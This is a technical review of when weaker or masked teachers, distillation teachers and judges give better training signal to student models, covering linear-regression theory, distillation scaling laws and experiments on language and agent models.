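$$\frac{(1-\Omega)(1-\zeta_i)}{\Omega\,\zeta_i^2+(1-\Omega)(1-\zeta_i)^2}$$

This factor is above 1 exactly when 1 − ζᵢ > Ω. The best teacher therefore amplifies the features the student learns well and shrinks the ones it learns badly. The factor and the threshold depend only on the variances and the number of examples, not on the true coefficients or the noise.

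A masked teacher has less freedom. It labels the data correctly from some features and ignores the rest, so tᵢ is either βᵢ or zero. Keeping feature i adds λᵢβᵢ²ζᵢ²/(1 − Ω) to the student's error, and dropping it adds λᵢβᵢ². The best mask therefore keeps a feature when

$$1-\zeta_i^2>\Omega$$

The best mask keeps every feature that the best teacher amplifies and some that that teacher shrinks. A feature that the student hardly learns has ζᵢ close to 1. If the labels include it, it adds almost 1/(1 − Ω) times its whole signal to the student's error, because the student misses the signal and also fits it as noise. Removing the feature from the labels leaves only the error from missing the signal.

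### A worked example with 200 examples

Let the variances be 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on (λᵢ = i⁻²), with 200 examples and unlimited features. Then τ is about 0.00006 and Ω is 0.499. The best teacher amplifies the first 127 features and shrinks the rest. The best masked teacher keeps the first 198.

The table covers four features. The error columns show how much each feature adds to the student's error, as a percentage of its contribution to the variance of the true labels.

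| Feature | Share the student learns | Error, true labels | Error, best mask | Best teacher multiplies by | Error, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.13 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 62% | 29% | 29% | 1.17 | 27% |
| 200 | 29% | 101% | 100% | 0.49 | 86% |
| 400 | 9% | 164% | 100% | 0.11 | 99% |

The amplification peaks at about 1.21 near feature 82. The first few features need almost no amplification, because the student learns them almost completely from true labels.

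The total error depends on where the signal is. In their own illustration, Ildiz and colleagues let feature i contribute i⁻¹·⁵ to the variance of the labels. With that choice and no noise, the formulas give these errors:

| Labels from | Teacher's own error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0 | 0.294 |
| The best masked teacher | 0.142 | 0.188 |
| The best teacher | 0.125 | 0.182 |

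The student of the perfect teacher has the largest error. The mask alone, which removes every feature after the 198th from the teacher, achieves almost all of the improvement without exaggerating any coefficients. Label noise would add about σ² to each student's error without changing their order.

Every student in the table is also less accurate than its teacher, which is always true of a masked teacher's student. The teacher's error comes entirely from the signal it ignores, and the student misses that signal too and makes further errors on the rest. The theorem therefore only compares this student with one trained on true labels, and it gives no example of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student outperforms its teacher.

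Ildiz and colleagues prove their error formula for variances that stay within fixed limits. An infinite sequence of variances that shrink toward zero violates this condition, so they use the formula as an estimate there. The estimate matched their simulations with 500 features.

### Why the student cannot do this for itself

In this example, the student would predict very badly if it dropped the later features and kept the true labels, a simpler remedy suggested by Savage's remark that a person can ignore an observation. A least-squares equation with 198 features and 200 examples is at the peak of double descent, and Belkin and colleagues' formula gives it an expected error of about 28. The labels still contain the signal from the missing features, and with only two more examples than features, the equation can average out very little of it. The masked teacher removes that signal from the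 labels, which requires knowing how much of each label comes from which features.

A penalty on large coefficients helps the student only a little. Ildiz and colleagues show that their rules carry over to ridge regression with a different value of τ. With true labels and the best possible ridge penalty, the error in the example falls from 0.294 to 0.270, far above the 0.188 that the mask achieves with no penalty. The mask's advantage therefore survives good regularisation, which usually removes the advantage of a simpler model over a fuller one.

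### Where the advantage disappears

If all features have the same variance, no teacher can improve on true labels. The student learns the same share n/p of every coefficient, and Ω also equals n/p, so the factor for the best teacher is exactly 1 and the best mask keeps every feature.

**More examples than parameters.** When n > p, the student recovers the teacher's coefficients without shrinking them, apart from an error due to noise that is the same for every teacher. Any difference between tᵢ and βᵢ therefore adds to the student's error, so true labels are best.

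A scaling law describes how error falls as the data grow. If feature i has variance i⁻ᵃ and contributes i⁻ᵇ to the variance of the labels, the student's error falls in proportion to n⁻⁽ᵇ⁻¹⁾ when b is below 2a + 1, and to n⁻²ᵃ when b is above it. This holds for true labels, for the best mask and for the best teacher, provided that any noise shrinks at least as fast. In the example the exponent is −1/2, so four times as many examples halve all three errors. Whether the student starts with 200 examples or 200,000, the best mask reduces its error as much as having about 2.4 times as many examples with true labels would. When b is below 2a + 1, the mask can't improve the exponent because n examples let the student learn roughly the first n features, and the signal beyond them shrinks at the same rate whatever the teacher does.

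The best mask also depends on the number of examples. With 2,000 examples, it keeps about 1,980 features. If the teacher still keeps only 198, its student's error never falls below 0.142, and a student trained on true labels does better from about 850 examples onwards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, derive the error that remains with such a teacher for a broader class of linear models. Even with unlimited data, the student fails to learn the part of the true signal that it could represent but its teacher cannot.

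Li and Cai (2026) show more generally in *Accuracy Is Not Value* why a student has to be biased to benefit from wrong labels. They model the student as a fixed linear operation on its labels. If the student keeps the part of the labels it can represent unchanged and discards the rest, its error is the error it would have with true labels plus the error it inherits from the teacher, so true labels are always at least as good. The teacher's labels can give better results only if the student also distorts the part it keeps, for instance by shrinking it. The teacher's mistakes can then cancel some of the shrinkage.

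### The test on images

Ildiz and colleagues also tested weak teachers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The student was a pretrained ResNet-50, a large image network. The teachers were three small networks with about 28,000, 58,000 and 127,000 parameters. Each student was more accurate than its teacher, but none was more accurate than the same ResNet-50 trained on true labels.

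They explain the second result by saying that the small networks did not select features as the masking rule requires. This is plausible, because small networks make many kinds of mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to label images correctly from exactly the features that ResNet-50 learns well. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation, because none of the teachers was built to ignore the right features.

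The students' gains over their teachers are also weaker evidence than they appear. ResNet-50 started with knowledge from earlier training that the small teacher networks lacked. The teachers also labelled the images they had been trained on, and a network is usually more accurate on those than on the new images used to score it.

### What Burns and colleagues showed in 2023

The experiments that made weak-to-strong generalization a research topic showed the same pattern. Burns and colleagues used language models whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, and tested them on 22 text classification tasks, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. When GPT-4 learned text tasks from a GPT-2-level teacher, it typically recovered about half the gap between that teacher and GPT-4 trained on true labels. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded confident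 predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The students recovered much less of the gap on the preference data, and no method worked consistently across all settings.

These results support the claim that a student can outperform its own teacher. They do not support the claim that a weak teacher's labels can be better than true ones, because the students usually did worse than models trained on true labels. They also do not show that a weak teacher produces a better student than a strong teacher does.

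Burns and colleagues suggest that the teacher only has to bring out what the student already knows, without teaching it anything new. They add that their setup may make this too easy, because the students' training text already contained many examples of people doing such tasks well. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how differences between the teacher's and student's knowledge affect the result, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the tasks. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher at 70% and reach 75% if each knows things the other doesn't. In that case the two models' combined knowledge has grown, so the improvement doesn't come from knowing less.

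More recent methods also try to avoid training the student on the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* uses a small set of true labels to predict which of the teacher's other labels are correct, then trains the student only on the most trustworthy ones. This removes whole examples and leaves the remaining labels unchanged, whereas a mask removes part of the signal from every label.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that most theory on the subject either leaves out how models train or covers only linear and random-feature models. But Burns and colleagues found the effect even when they froze the large model and trained only a linear layer on top, which is the setting closest to the theory.

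### When a student beats its own teacher

Several papers from 2026 prove that a student can be more accurate than its teacher. In most of them, the teacher's weakness is that it has fitted noise, and something prevents the student from copying all of that noise.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compute fixed random functions of the input and train only the weights that combine them, with a ridge penalty. The teacher learns from n noisy true labels. The student then learns from fresh inputs labeled by the teacher.

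What matters is how many directions in the data each model effectively fits, starting with the ones of highest variance. Write this number as nᶻ for the teacher and nʷ for the student. More examples, more random functions or a weaker penalty all raise it. A model that fits too few directions misses signal, and one that fits too many fits noise. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove the following about the exponents of the two scaling laws:

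- The student's exponent can be better only if z > w, so that the teacher fits more directions than the student.
- If noise dominates the teacher's error, a student with a suitable size and penalty can always achieve a better exponent.
- If missing signal dominates, the conditions are much narrower. The student needs more random functions than the teacher, and the signal has to be concentrated strongly enough in the leading directions. Improvement is then possible even when the teacher learned from labels without noise.
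- If the teacher's size and penalty are already the best ones, no student can achieve a better exponent.

The signal from the worked example shows how large the improvement can be. Suppose the labels now have noise of constant variance σ², and the teacher fits them exactly, with almost no penalty and a very large number of random functions. Then z = 1, and the noise adds roughly σ² to the teacher's error however much data it has. If the student has w = 2/3 and as many examples as the teacher, its error falls in proportion to n^(−1/3). No method can guarantee a faster rate for signals of this kind. With a thousand times more data, the student's error falls to about a tenth of its previous value, while the teacher's barely changes.

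The student reaches a better exponent than its teacher because it has the right penalty, which the teacher lacked. A teacher with that penalty would have had the same exponent, so the improvement comes from correcting the teacher's bad tuning and doesn't depend on the teacher knowing less.

Limiting the number of training examples can replace a penalty. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, teacher and student have the same features and no penalty, and both fit their labels exactly. With very few teacher-labelled examples, the student misses most of the signal. With enough of them, it copies the teacher completely, including its noise. In between, it can keep more of the signal than of the noise. The numbers of examples that help may form a single interval, form two separate intervals or include every number below p, depending on the noise and on how fast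 the variances fall.

Stopping early has a similar effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues analyse models that go through their examples once, adjusting their coefficients a little after each one. The student inherits all of the teacher's error in the directions it has learned, but only a small fraction in the others. They prove that the student outperforms its teacher if it has enough teacher-labelled examples, both models can represent the whole true rule, and all the signal lies in a limited number of leading directions. The result doesn't cover a masked teacher, which can't represent the features it ignores. In a simulation, the student was most accurate partway through training.

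Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error can shrink like the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error fell to a tenth of its value, the student's would fall to about a hundredth. They derive this for one kind of network and a very regular target, assuming the random features can be treated as normally distributed. The result is consistent with the rule that no student improves on the exponent of an optimally tuned teacher, because their teacher is optimal only for its own limited width, while Wu, Chen and colleagues also let the tuned teacher be as wide as necessary.

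### Why the teacher's labels cannot settle the matter

A student can lose what its teacher got right as easily as what the teacher got wrong. Li and Cai give an example with three independent quantities u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The teacher's labels are 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z.

If the true rule is u/2 + v, the teacher was right about v, and the mean squared error rises from 3.25 for the teacher to 4.25 for the student. If the true rule is −u/2 − v, the teacher was wrong about v, and the error falls from 11.25 to 8.25. The inputs and the teacher's labels are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from unlabelled data, however much we have, whether the student has improved. We also need some true labels or outside knowledge of how the teacher makes its mistakes.

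The teacher's accuracy isn't enough to predict the student's either. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student has the lower error when the teachers' largest error lies outside what the student can represent.

### Why a better scaling law does not contradict Ildiz and colleagues

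Ildiz and colleagues prove that even the best teacher does not change the exponent of the scaling law. Wu, Chen and colleagues make a different comparison and prove that a student can have a better exponent than its teacher.

| | Ildiz and colleagues | Wu, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the student with | The same student trained on true labels | Its own teacher |
| Teacher | Any chosen coefficients, including the true ones | Learned from n noisy labels |
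| Student's penalty | None in the scaling result | Adjustable |
| Noise | Shrinks as the data grow | May stay constant |
| Result | Lower error, same exponent | Better exponent, unless the teacher is optimally tuned |

Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to regularisation, since Ildiz and colleagues' scaling result is for students trained without a penalty. That explains part of the contrast, because such students have no good way to filter out constant noise. But the change of benchmark matters at least as much, because a badly tuned teacher can have an arbitrarily poor scaling law and so be easy to beat. The teachers in Wu, Chen and colleagues' analysis learn from true labels, and the best exponent they find for any student equals the best for any teacher. Their students therefore never scale better than a well-tuned model trained on true labels.

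## Why do stronger teachers sometimes produce weaker students?

Ildiz and colleagues' theorem compares a teacher's labels with true ones. Experiments on real networks more often compare teachers with each other, and some show a capacity gap, where teachers beyond a certain strength give worse results for a given student. This finding is older than large language models. According to Ma's *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Cho and Hariharan found in 2019 that stopping an image classifier's training early could make it a better teacher.

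In newer experiments, a teacher may supply probabilities for each word of an existing text, write answers for the student to copy, or score answers that the student has written. Stronger teachers have sometimes produced weaker students in all three settings, but probably not always for the same reason.

### Lu and Liu's 24 teachers

Lu and Liu trained teachers of four sizes on six amounts of text, from 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. They used each teacher to help train the same 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. For each teacher, they tried six values from 0.2 to 1 for λ, the weight on the teacher's probabilities, and reported the best result. The table shows the student's benchmark gains over training without a teacher.

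| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | 0.9% |
| 30 billion | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 50 billion | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 80 billion | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 billion | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

These are relative changes, so even the 4.3% in the bottom row is only a rise in average accuracy from 40.1% to about 41.7%.

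Up to 100 billion tokens, the largest teacher was the best or within 0.2 points of the best. At 300 billion, the teacher the same size as the student came first and the largest teacher fell to third. The largest teacher's gain had peaked at 30 billion tokens.

The effect is milder when measured by perplexity. On unseen text from the same source as the training data, the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens reduced the student's perplexity by 3.3% (1.7B), 4.3% (3.8B) and 4.0% (8.0B), so both larger teachers still helped more than the one the same size as the student. On 11 other collections of text, including code, news and legal cases, the reductions were 7.6%, 7.4% and 7.2%.

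The best teacher also depended on the student's size. When all teachers and students trained on 50 billion tokens, students with 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters gained most on the benchmarks from the 8.0B teacher. The two smaller students did better with the 3.8B teacher, but only by 0.8 and 0.2 points. This is consistent with small students having trouble using very strong teachers.

Lu and Liu also trained the 1.7B student on 300 billion tokens, as many as its teachers were trained on, with λ fixed at 0.2. The same-size teacher, which had ranked first in the main experiment, now produced a gain of only 1.0%, compared with 3.4% for the 3.8B teacher and 3.1% for the 8.0B teacher.

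### Are the differences larger than the noise?

Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and Lu and Liu chose λ using the same benchmark scores they report. When they instead chose one λ per teacher using all 27 of their measures together, the benchmark gains for the 300-billion-token teachers were 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8%, and the same-size teacher's lead over the largest shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4.

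Most of the original 1.5-point lead comes from one benchmark, ANLI, and without it the lead is about 0.4 points. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score 33.3%. The largest teacher scored only 33.9%, its student scored 30.3%, and the same-size teacher's student scored 35.9%. If we treat the 15 benchmarks as a sample of possible ones, the full lead has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

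The evidence for the largest teacher's early peak is no stronger. Its student's gain fell from 4.3% to 2.8% when the teacher's training increased from 30 billion to 300 billion tokens, but ANLI and CommonsenseQA account for the whole drop. None of the models scored more than about 3 points above chance on either benchmark. On the other 13 benchmarks, the average gain was about 3.3% at both training lengths.

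The perplexity results are better evidence of a decline. When the largest teacher's training increased from 100 billion to 300 billion tokens, the student's improvement on other texts fell from 8.9% to 7.2%, and it fell on all 11 collections. All 11 comparisons involve the same two students, though, so a repeat with new random seeds would be useful. Part of the drop may be due to the teacher itself getting worse, since on the two collections of code its own perplexity got slightly worse with the extra training and the student's improvement fell by 3 to 4.5 points.

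Lu and Liu's results are therefore good evidence that the benefit of a stronger teacher levels off, but weak evidence that the strongest teachers lower benchmark accuracy.

### Soft labels and noise

A teacher that predicts worse than its student can still help because a text shows only one of the words that could have come next. Suppose that after some passage the next word is "rain" 60% of the time, "snow" 30% and "hail" 10%. If the word in the text happens to be "hail", the label from the text puts 100% on "hail". A teacher's probabilities (its soft label) of 50%, 30% and 20% are much closer to the truth.

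Let $p_k$ be the true probability of word k and $q_k$ the teacher's. A label from the text has an expected squared distance from the true probabilities of

$$V=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

If the student sees m similar passages, it can average their labels, which reduces this error to V/m. The teacher's error is

$$E=\sum_k (q_k-p_k)^2$$

Averaging does not reduce E, because the teacher makes the same mistake every time. With weight λ on the teacher, the total error is

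$$(1-\lambda)^2\,\frac{V}{m}+\lambda^2E$$

and the best weight is

$$\lambda=\frac{V/m}{V/m+E}$$

This is the same balance of variance and bias as in shrinking a regression coefficient. In the example, V = 0.54 and E = 0.02. With one passage the best λ is 0.96. With 27 passages the text and the teacher are equally accurate, and with 100 the best λ is only 0.21. (Language models train on a logarithmic loss instead of squared distance, so the exact numbers would differ.)

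Several of Lu and Liu's results fit this account. The best λ was usually 0.2 for their weakest teachers and 0.8 for their strongest, as expected if stronger teachers have a smaller E. The weakest teacher increased the student's perplexity on the training source by 69% with λ = 1, but by only 2.9% with λ = 0.2.

Distillation also helped more when the next token was harder to predict. Lu and Liu sorted about 500,000 tokens per model by how uncertain the untaught student was about them. Distillation lowered perplexity by up to 1% on the easiest tokens and by 4% to 12% on the hardest. They conclude that distillation is not a form of regularisation, because label smoothing, a standard regulariser that moves a little probability from the true word to all the others, should help most on easy tokens. Noise reduction should help most on hard tokens, because when the next word is certain, V is zero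 and a teacher has no noise to remove.

Lu and Liu offer a different explanation, that the teacher helps the student predict words it would otherwise miss. The taught student's perplexity fell by 30% to 40% on tokens where the correct word was among the teacher's top ten guesses but not the untaught student's. It rose by 55% to 65% on tokens where the correct word was among the untaught student's top ten but not the teacher's. Some of this would probably happen without any teacher, because Lu and Liu sorted the tokens by the untaught student's hits and misses. A second untaught student, trained with another random seed, would get some of the misses right and some of the hits wrong.

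Even a teacher of the same size as the student, with the same amount of training, raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.5%. The teacher was trained on a different random selection from the same pool of text, so the student learned indirectly from more than 50 billion tokens. The teacher had learned no more than the student would have learned alone, but some of what it had learned was different.

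Noise reduction can explain why weak teachers help, but not why a stronger teacher would produce a weaker student, because a teacher whose probabilities are closer to the truth should always be at least as useful.

### A scaling law with a best teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a formula that predicts a student's performance from its size, its training and its teacher. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities (λ = 1). The formula predicts loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity:

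$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{g}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss that the same student would reach without a teacher, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. The other letters are positive constants, which Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their experiments.

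The first term on the right falls as the teacher improves. The rest of the formula measures how poorly the student imitates the teacher. This imitation error shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer, but grows as the teacher improves. As the teacher gets stronger, the student's loss therefore falls at first, then rises once the imitation error grows faster than the first term falls.

For strong teachers, the large bracket is close to 1 and the formula reduces to

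$$L_S\approx L_T+\frac{K}{L_T^{\,c_0}}$$

where K stands for the last bracket. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best teacher is the one whose loss equals $c_0$ times the student's failure to imitate it. The next table uses invented values, with $c_0$ = 9 and K chosen so that imperfect imitation adds 0.20 when the teacher's loss is 2.4.

| Teacher's loss | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
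| Added by imperfect imitation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Student's loss | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.64 | 3.03 |

The best teacher here has a loss of 2.33. For a larger student with half the value of K, the best teacher's loss is 2.18. Better students therefore need better teachers, and Busbridge and colleagues found that the optimal teacher's loss falls as a power of the student's size.

The fitted law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. But with positive constants, it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, and some students in the experiments outperformed their teachers.

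A teacher's size and training affect the student in this law only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found that this held on text from their training source when λ was high, but not on other texts or the benchmarks. Among teachers with the same loss, smaller ones trained on more text often gave better results on other texts. A scaling law for loss on one kind of text may therefore not predict which teacher is best for another purpose.

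Under the law, a student trained on enough tokens of text alone also catches up with or overtakes one distilled from any teacher, as one would expect from the noise account. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the computation used to train a new teacher for a single student, distillation never beat ordinary training. It saves computation only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

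### How a better teacher can hide what the student could learn

Busbridge and colleagues also reproduced the capacity gap in small networks trained on synthetic data and in kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input and limits the size of the weights.

Suppose the true rule is a sum of five independent components, each with a weight of 1. The teacher can use the first m components, but its squared weights can sum to at most 2. The student can use only the first two components and copies the teacher's weights on them exactly. The table gives the squared errors.

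| Components the teacher can use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's weight on each | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's error | 4 | 3 | 2.10 | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Student's error | 4 | 3 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.27 |

The teacher improves with every component it gains. But beyond two components, it has to make room for ones the student can't use by reducing the weights on the ones the student can use. The student copies the smaller weights and gets worse.

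In this example, training on true labels would give the student an error of 3, the same as training with the best teacher. The teacher with two components avoids the distortion that a stronger teacher introduces, but it doesn't correct any flaw in the student.

The masked-teacher theorem, in which partial labels can beat true ones, doesn't carry over directly to these language models because it requires a student with more parameters than examples. Lu and Liu's student was trained on about 29 tokens per parameter and saw each token once. The theorem also leaves out differences in label noise, which account for much of the difference between soft labels and real text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' theory is closer to this setting because it covers models that see each example once, but it compares students with their own teachers, not with students of stronger teachers.

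### Where stronger teachers keep helping

Some experiments show no decline. In the jet-tagging study, stronger teachers were better for every student. The benchmark gain of Lu and Liu's 8.0-billion-parameter student rose steadily from −0.3% to 3.1% as its teacher's size increased from 0.7 to 8.0 billion parameters.

A U-shaped law can accommodate a study that finds stronger teachers are better, if all the teachers in the study lie on the left side of the U. This also makes the law easy to defend after the fact. A good test would predict the turning point for a new student, then train that student with teachers on both sides of it.

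Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the turning point depends on how long the student trains as well as on size. This may be why the same-size teacher lost its lead when Lu and Liu extended the student's training to 300 billion tokens.

### When all the answers are correct

Many developers now train student models on answers that a teacher model has written. The training data contain only the teacher's words, not its probabilities, so soft labels can't explain why some teachers produce better students than others. Researchers can also keep only the correct answers, which removes differences in label accuracy.

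In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared nine teachers on three sets of mathematics problems. They kept only the questions that all nine had answered correctly and trained Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on each teacher's answers. More accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students.

This comparison removes one of a strong teacher's main advantages, its ability to solve problems the others can't. It shows that students can learn more from some correct answers than from others, but not that a developer who used every correct answer from each teacher would do better with a weak one.

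Hu and colleagues then chose answers to suit each student. Their pool came from 30 teachers, and for each correct answer they estimated how much training on it would change the student's weights:

$$S=(1-w)\,d_A^2\,\|\mu_A\|^2+w\,d_A d_Q\,(\mu_A\cdot\mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the average negative log probabilities the student assigns to the tokens in the answer and the question. The vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are averages of the student's internal representations of the same tokens, and w balances the two terms. A low score means that the answer is close to what the student might have generated. For each question, the method picks an answer at random from the lowest-scoring fifth of the pool.

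For the three Qwen2.5 students, this method had the highest average across six tests. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 60.3, compared with 56.8 for the next best of seven other selection methods. Using the full score also worked better than using only the part that measures surprise.

Some of the other methods seem to have made the students worse. After training with one of them, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 20.6% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 89.4% with the method of Hu and colleagues. Their main comparison omits the students' scores before training, so part of the benefit may be that low-score answers do less harm. The method also mixes answers from many teachers, so its success supports matching answers to the student rather than choosing a weaker teacher.

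### What a strong agent leaves out

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that solve computing tasks by typing commands. Four teachers each supplied about 8,100 successful attempts at the same tasks. Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 students on each teacher's attempts and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table also gives the share of each teacher's actions that followed a relevant check, such as reading a file before editing it.

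| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per task | Actions after a relevant check | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

At both student sizes, the weakest agent's students scored highest and the strongest agent's scored lowest. Of the agents in between, GLM-5 scored higher than Qwen3.5-Plus and its students did at least as well, so the order isn't completely reversed. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the 5-point gap between the best and worst students is about four or five tasks, averaged over three trials.

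Yang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Length.** They compared the shortest and longest successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at the same hard tasks. The longer ones produced slightly worse students, so length alone doesn't help.
- **Recovery from errors.** They kept 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's attempt contained an error message. DeepSeek-V3.2 still produced the best students, with 19.1% for the 32B model, compared with 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.
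- **Checking before acting.** From repeated attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at the same tasks, they selected those with more or fewer relevant checks. The 32B student scored 14.6% with more checks and 11.8% with fewer.

Another test left the checks in the text but did not train the student to produce them. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. This also removed about 40% of the turns the student learned from, so a smaller version of the test removed either relevant checks or other checks, with the same number of turns removed in each case. The score fell to 17.2% without the relevant checks and to 19.7% without the others.

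The most informative experiment changed the behaviour of a single teacher. Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything. The share of its actions that followed a relevant check rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student improved from 15.4% to 19.5%. Claude's success rate on the training tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%.

The teacher became better at both the task and teaching, so weakness does not explain why the other teachers were useful. A strong agent can probably guess a file's contents more often and skip reading it. A student that copies the attempt learns to skip that step too, but lacks the knowledge that made skipping it safe. The student's limited capacity matters only indirectly here, since the same student learned more from the same teacher once the missing steps were visible.

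### When the teacher scores the student's own work

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student chose. The training signal for a token is

$$d=\log p_{\text{teacher}}-\log p_{\text{student}}$$

A positive value makes the student more likely to choose that token again, and a negative value makes it less likely. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which a fixed set of answers doesn't provide.

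Ma compared three teachers for a 9-billion-parameter student on 172 programming problems. One was a copy of the student that had improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that work. The other two were separately trained Qwen models that were much better at programming. Before training, the student averaged 7.10 out of 100.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average value of d at the start | Student's score after ten updates |
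|---|---|---|---|
| Improved copy of the student | 14.65 | −0.021 | 13.00 to 14.03 (three runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.42 | −0.121 | 3.65 and 3.71 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 34.99 | −0.123 | 3.07 and 3.40 |

These differences are large and appeared in every run. With either stronger teacher, the student fell below its starting score within two updates. Its reasoning during training shrank from about 60,000 tokens to about 1,500.

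Limited capacity could explain why a student learns little from a strong teacher, but not why training makes the student worse than it was before. The student already had enough capacity for its earlier performance, so the training procedure must have caused the decline.

Song and Zheng describe one way this can happen. When a teacher gives a token a low score, the update makes that token less likely but doesn't show the student what to write instead. The student's internal scores for the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose the student gives token A 70%, B 29% and C 1%, and the teacher strongly favours C. If the student writes A, the update raises B's internal score 29 times as much as C's. The update directly reinforces C only when the student writes it, about once in 100 attempts. A teacher close to the student will seldom favour a token that the student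 almost never writes.

Nobody has shown that this caused the collapse in Ma's experiment, though Ma did rule out some simpler causes. Removing the part of the signal that penalised long answers didn't prevent the drop in performance with either teacher. At one-sixth of the learning rate, the student of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 4.48, still well below 7.10.

Ma then preregistered a prediction that, in competition mathematics, the better teacher would be the one that gave the student's own reasoning a higher probability. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and an accuracy of 47.4%. A teacher that was an improved descendant of the student, with an accuracy of 57.0%, raised the student's accuracy to 55.2%. A 32-billion-parameter teacher with an accuracy of 77.4% raised it only to 48.2%. The difference of 7.0 points has a 95% interval from 4.9 to 9.2. As predicted, the descendant gave the student's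 reasoning a higher probability than the larger teacher did.

### Is closeness enough?

A useful teacher has to be better than the student as well as close to it. The closest possible teacher is the student itself, but when Ma used a frozen copy of the programming student as its teacher, slightly adjusted to favour its most likely tokens, the score rose by only 1.77 points. The improved copy raised it by 6.94 points in the matching run.

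The same measure failed on a second programming student, which had first learned from answers written by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Flash). The first student's improved copy was again the closest teacher, but the new student's score fell by 1.28 with that teacher and rose by 0.48 with Flash, though neither change was clearly different from zero. Ma also cites an experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter teacher started closest to two students, but a different teacher made them more accurate.

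Both of Ma's successful teachers were derived from their students, so shared ancestry could explain the results as well as closeness does. The mathematics teacher had also been trained on the problems used for distillation, an advantage the stronger outside teachers lacked.

One teacher model in Ma's study could help separate the effect of strength from that of closeness within a single family. It is the improved programming copy after 40 of its 124 updates, which scored 12.13 and was even closer to the student, with an average d of −0.003. Nobody has yet reported how well it teaches. To test whether ancestry matters, Ma suggests adding a separately trained teacher that matches the improved copy in both score and closeness. If that teacher works equally well, closeness is probably what matters. If it fails, descent from the same model matters in some way that average d does not measure.

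## Can a less accurate judge or reward model give better training feedback?

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, unlike the teachers in on-policy distillation, which score every token. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If it gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

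$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

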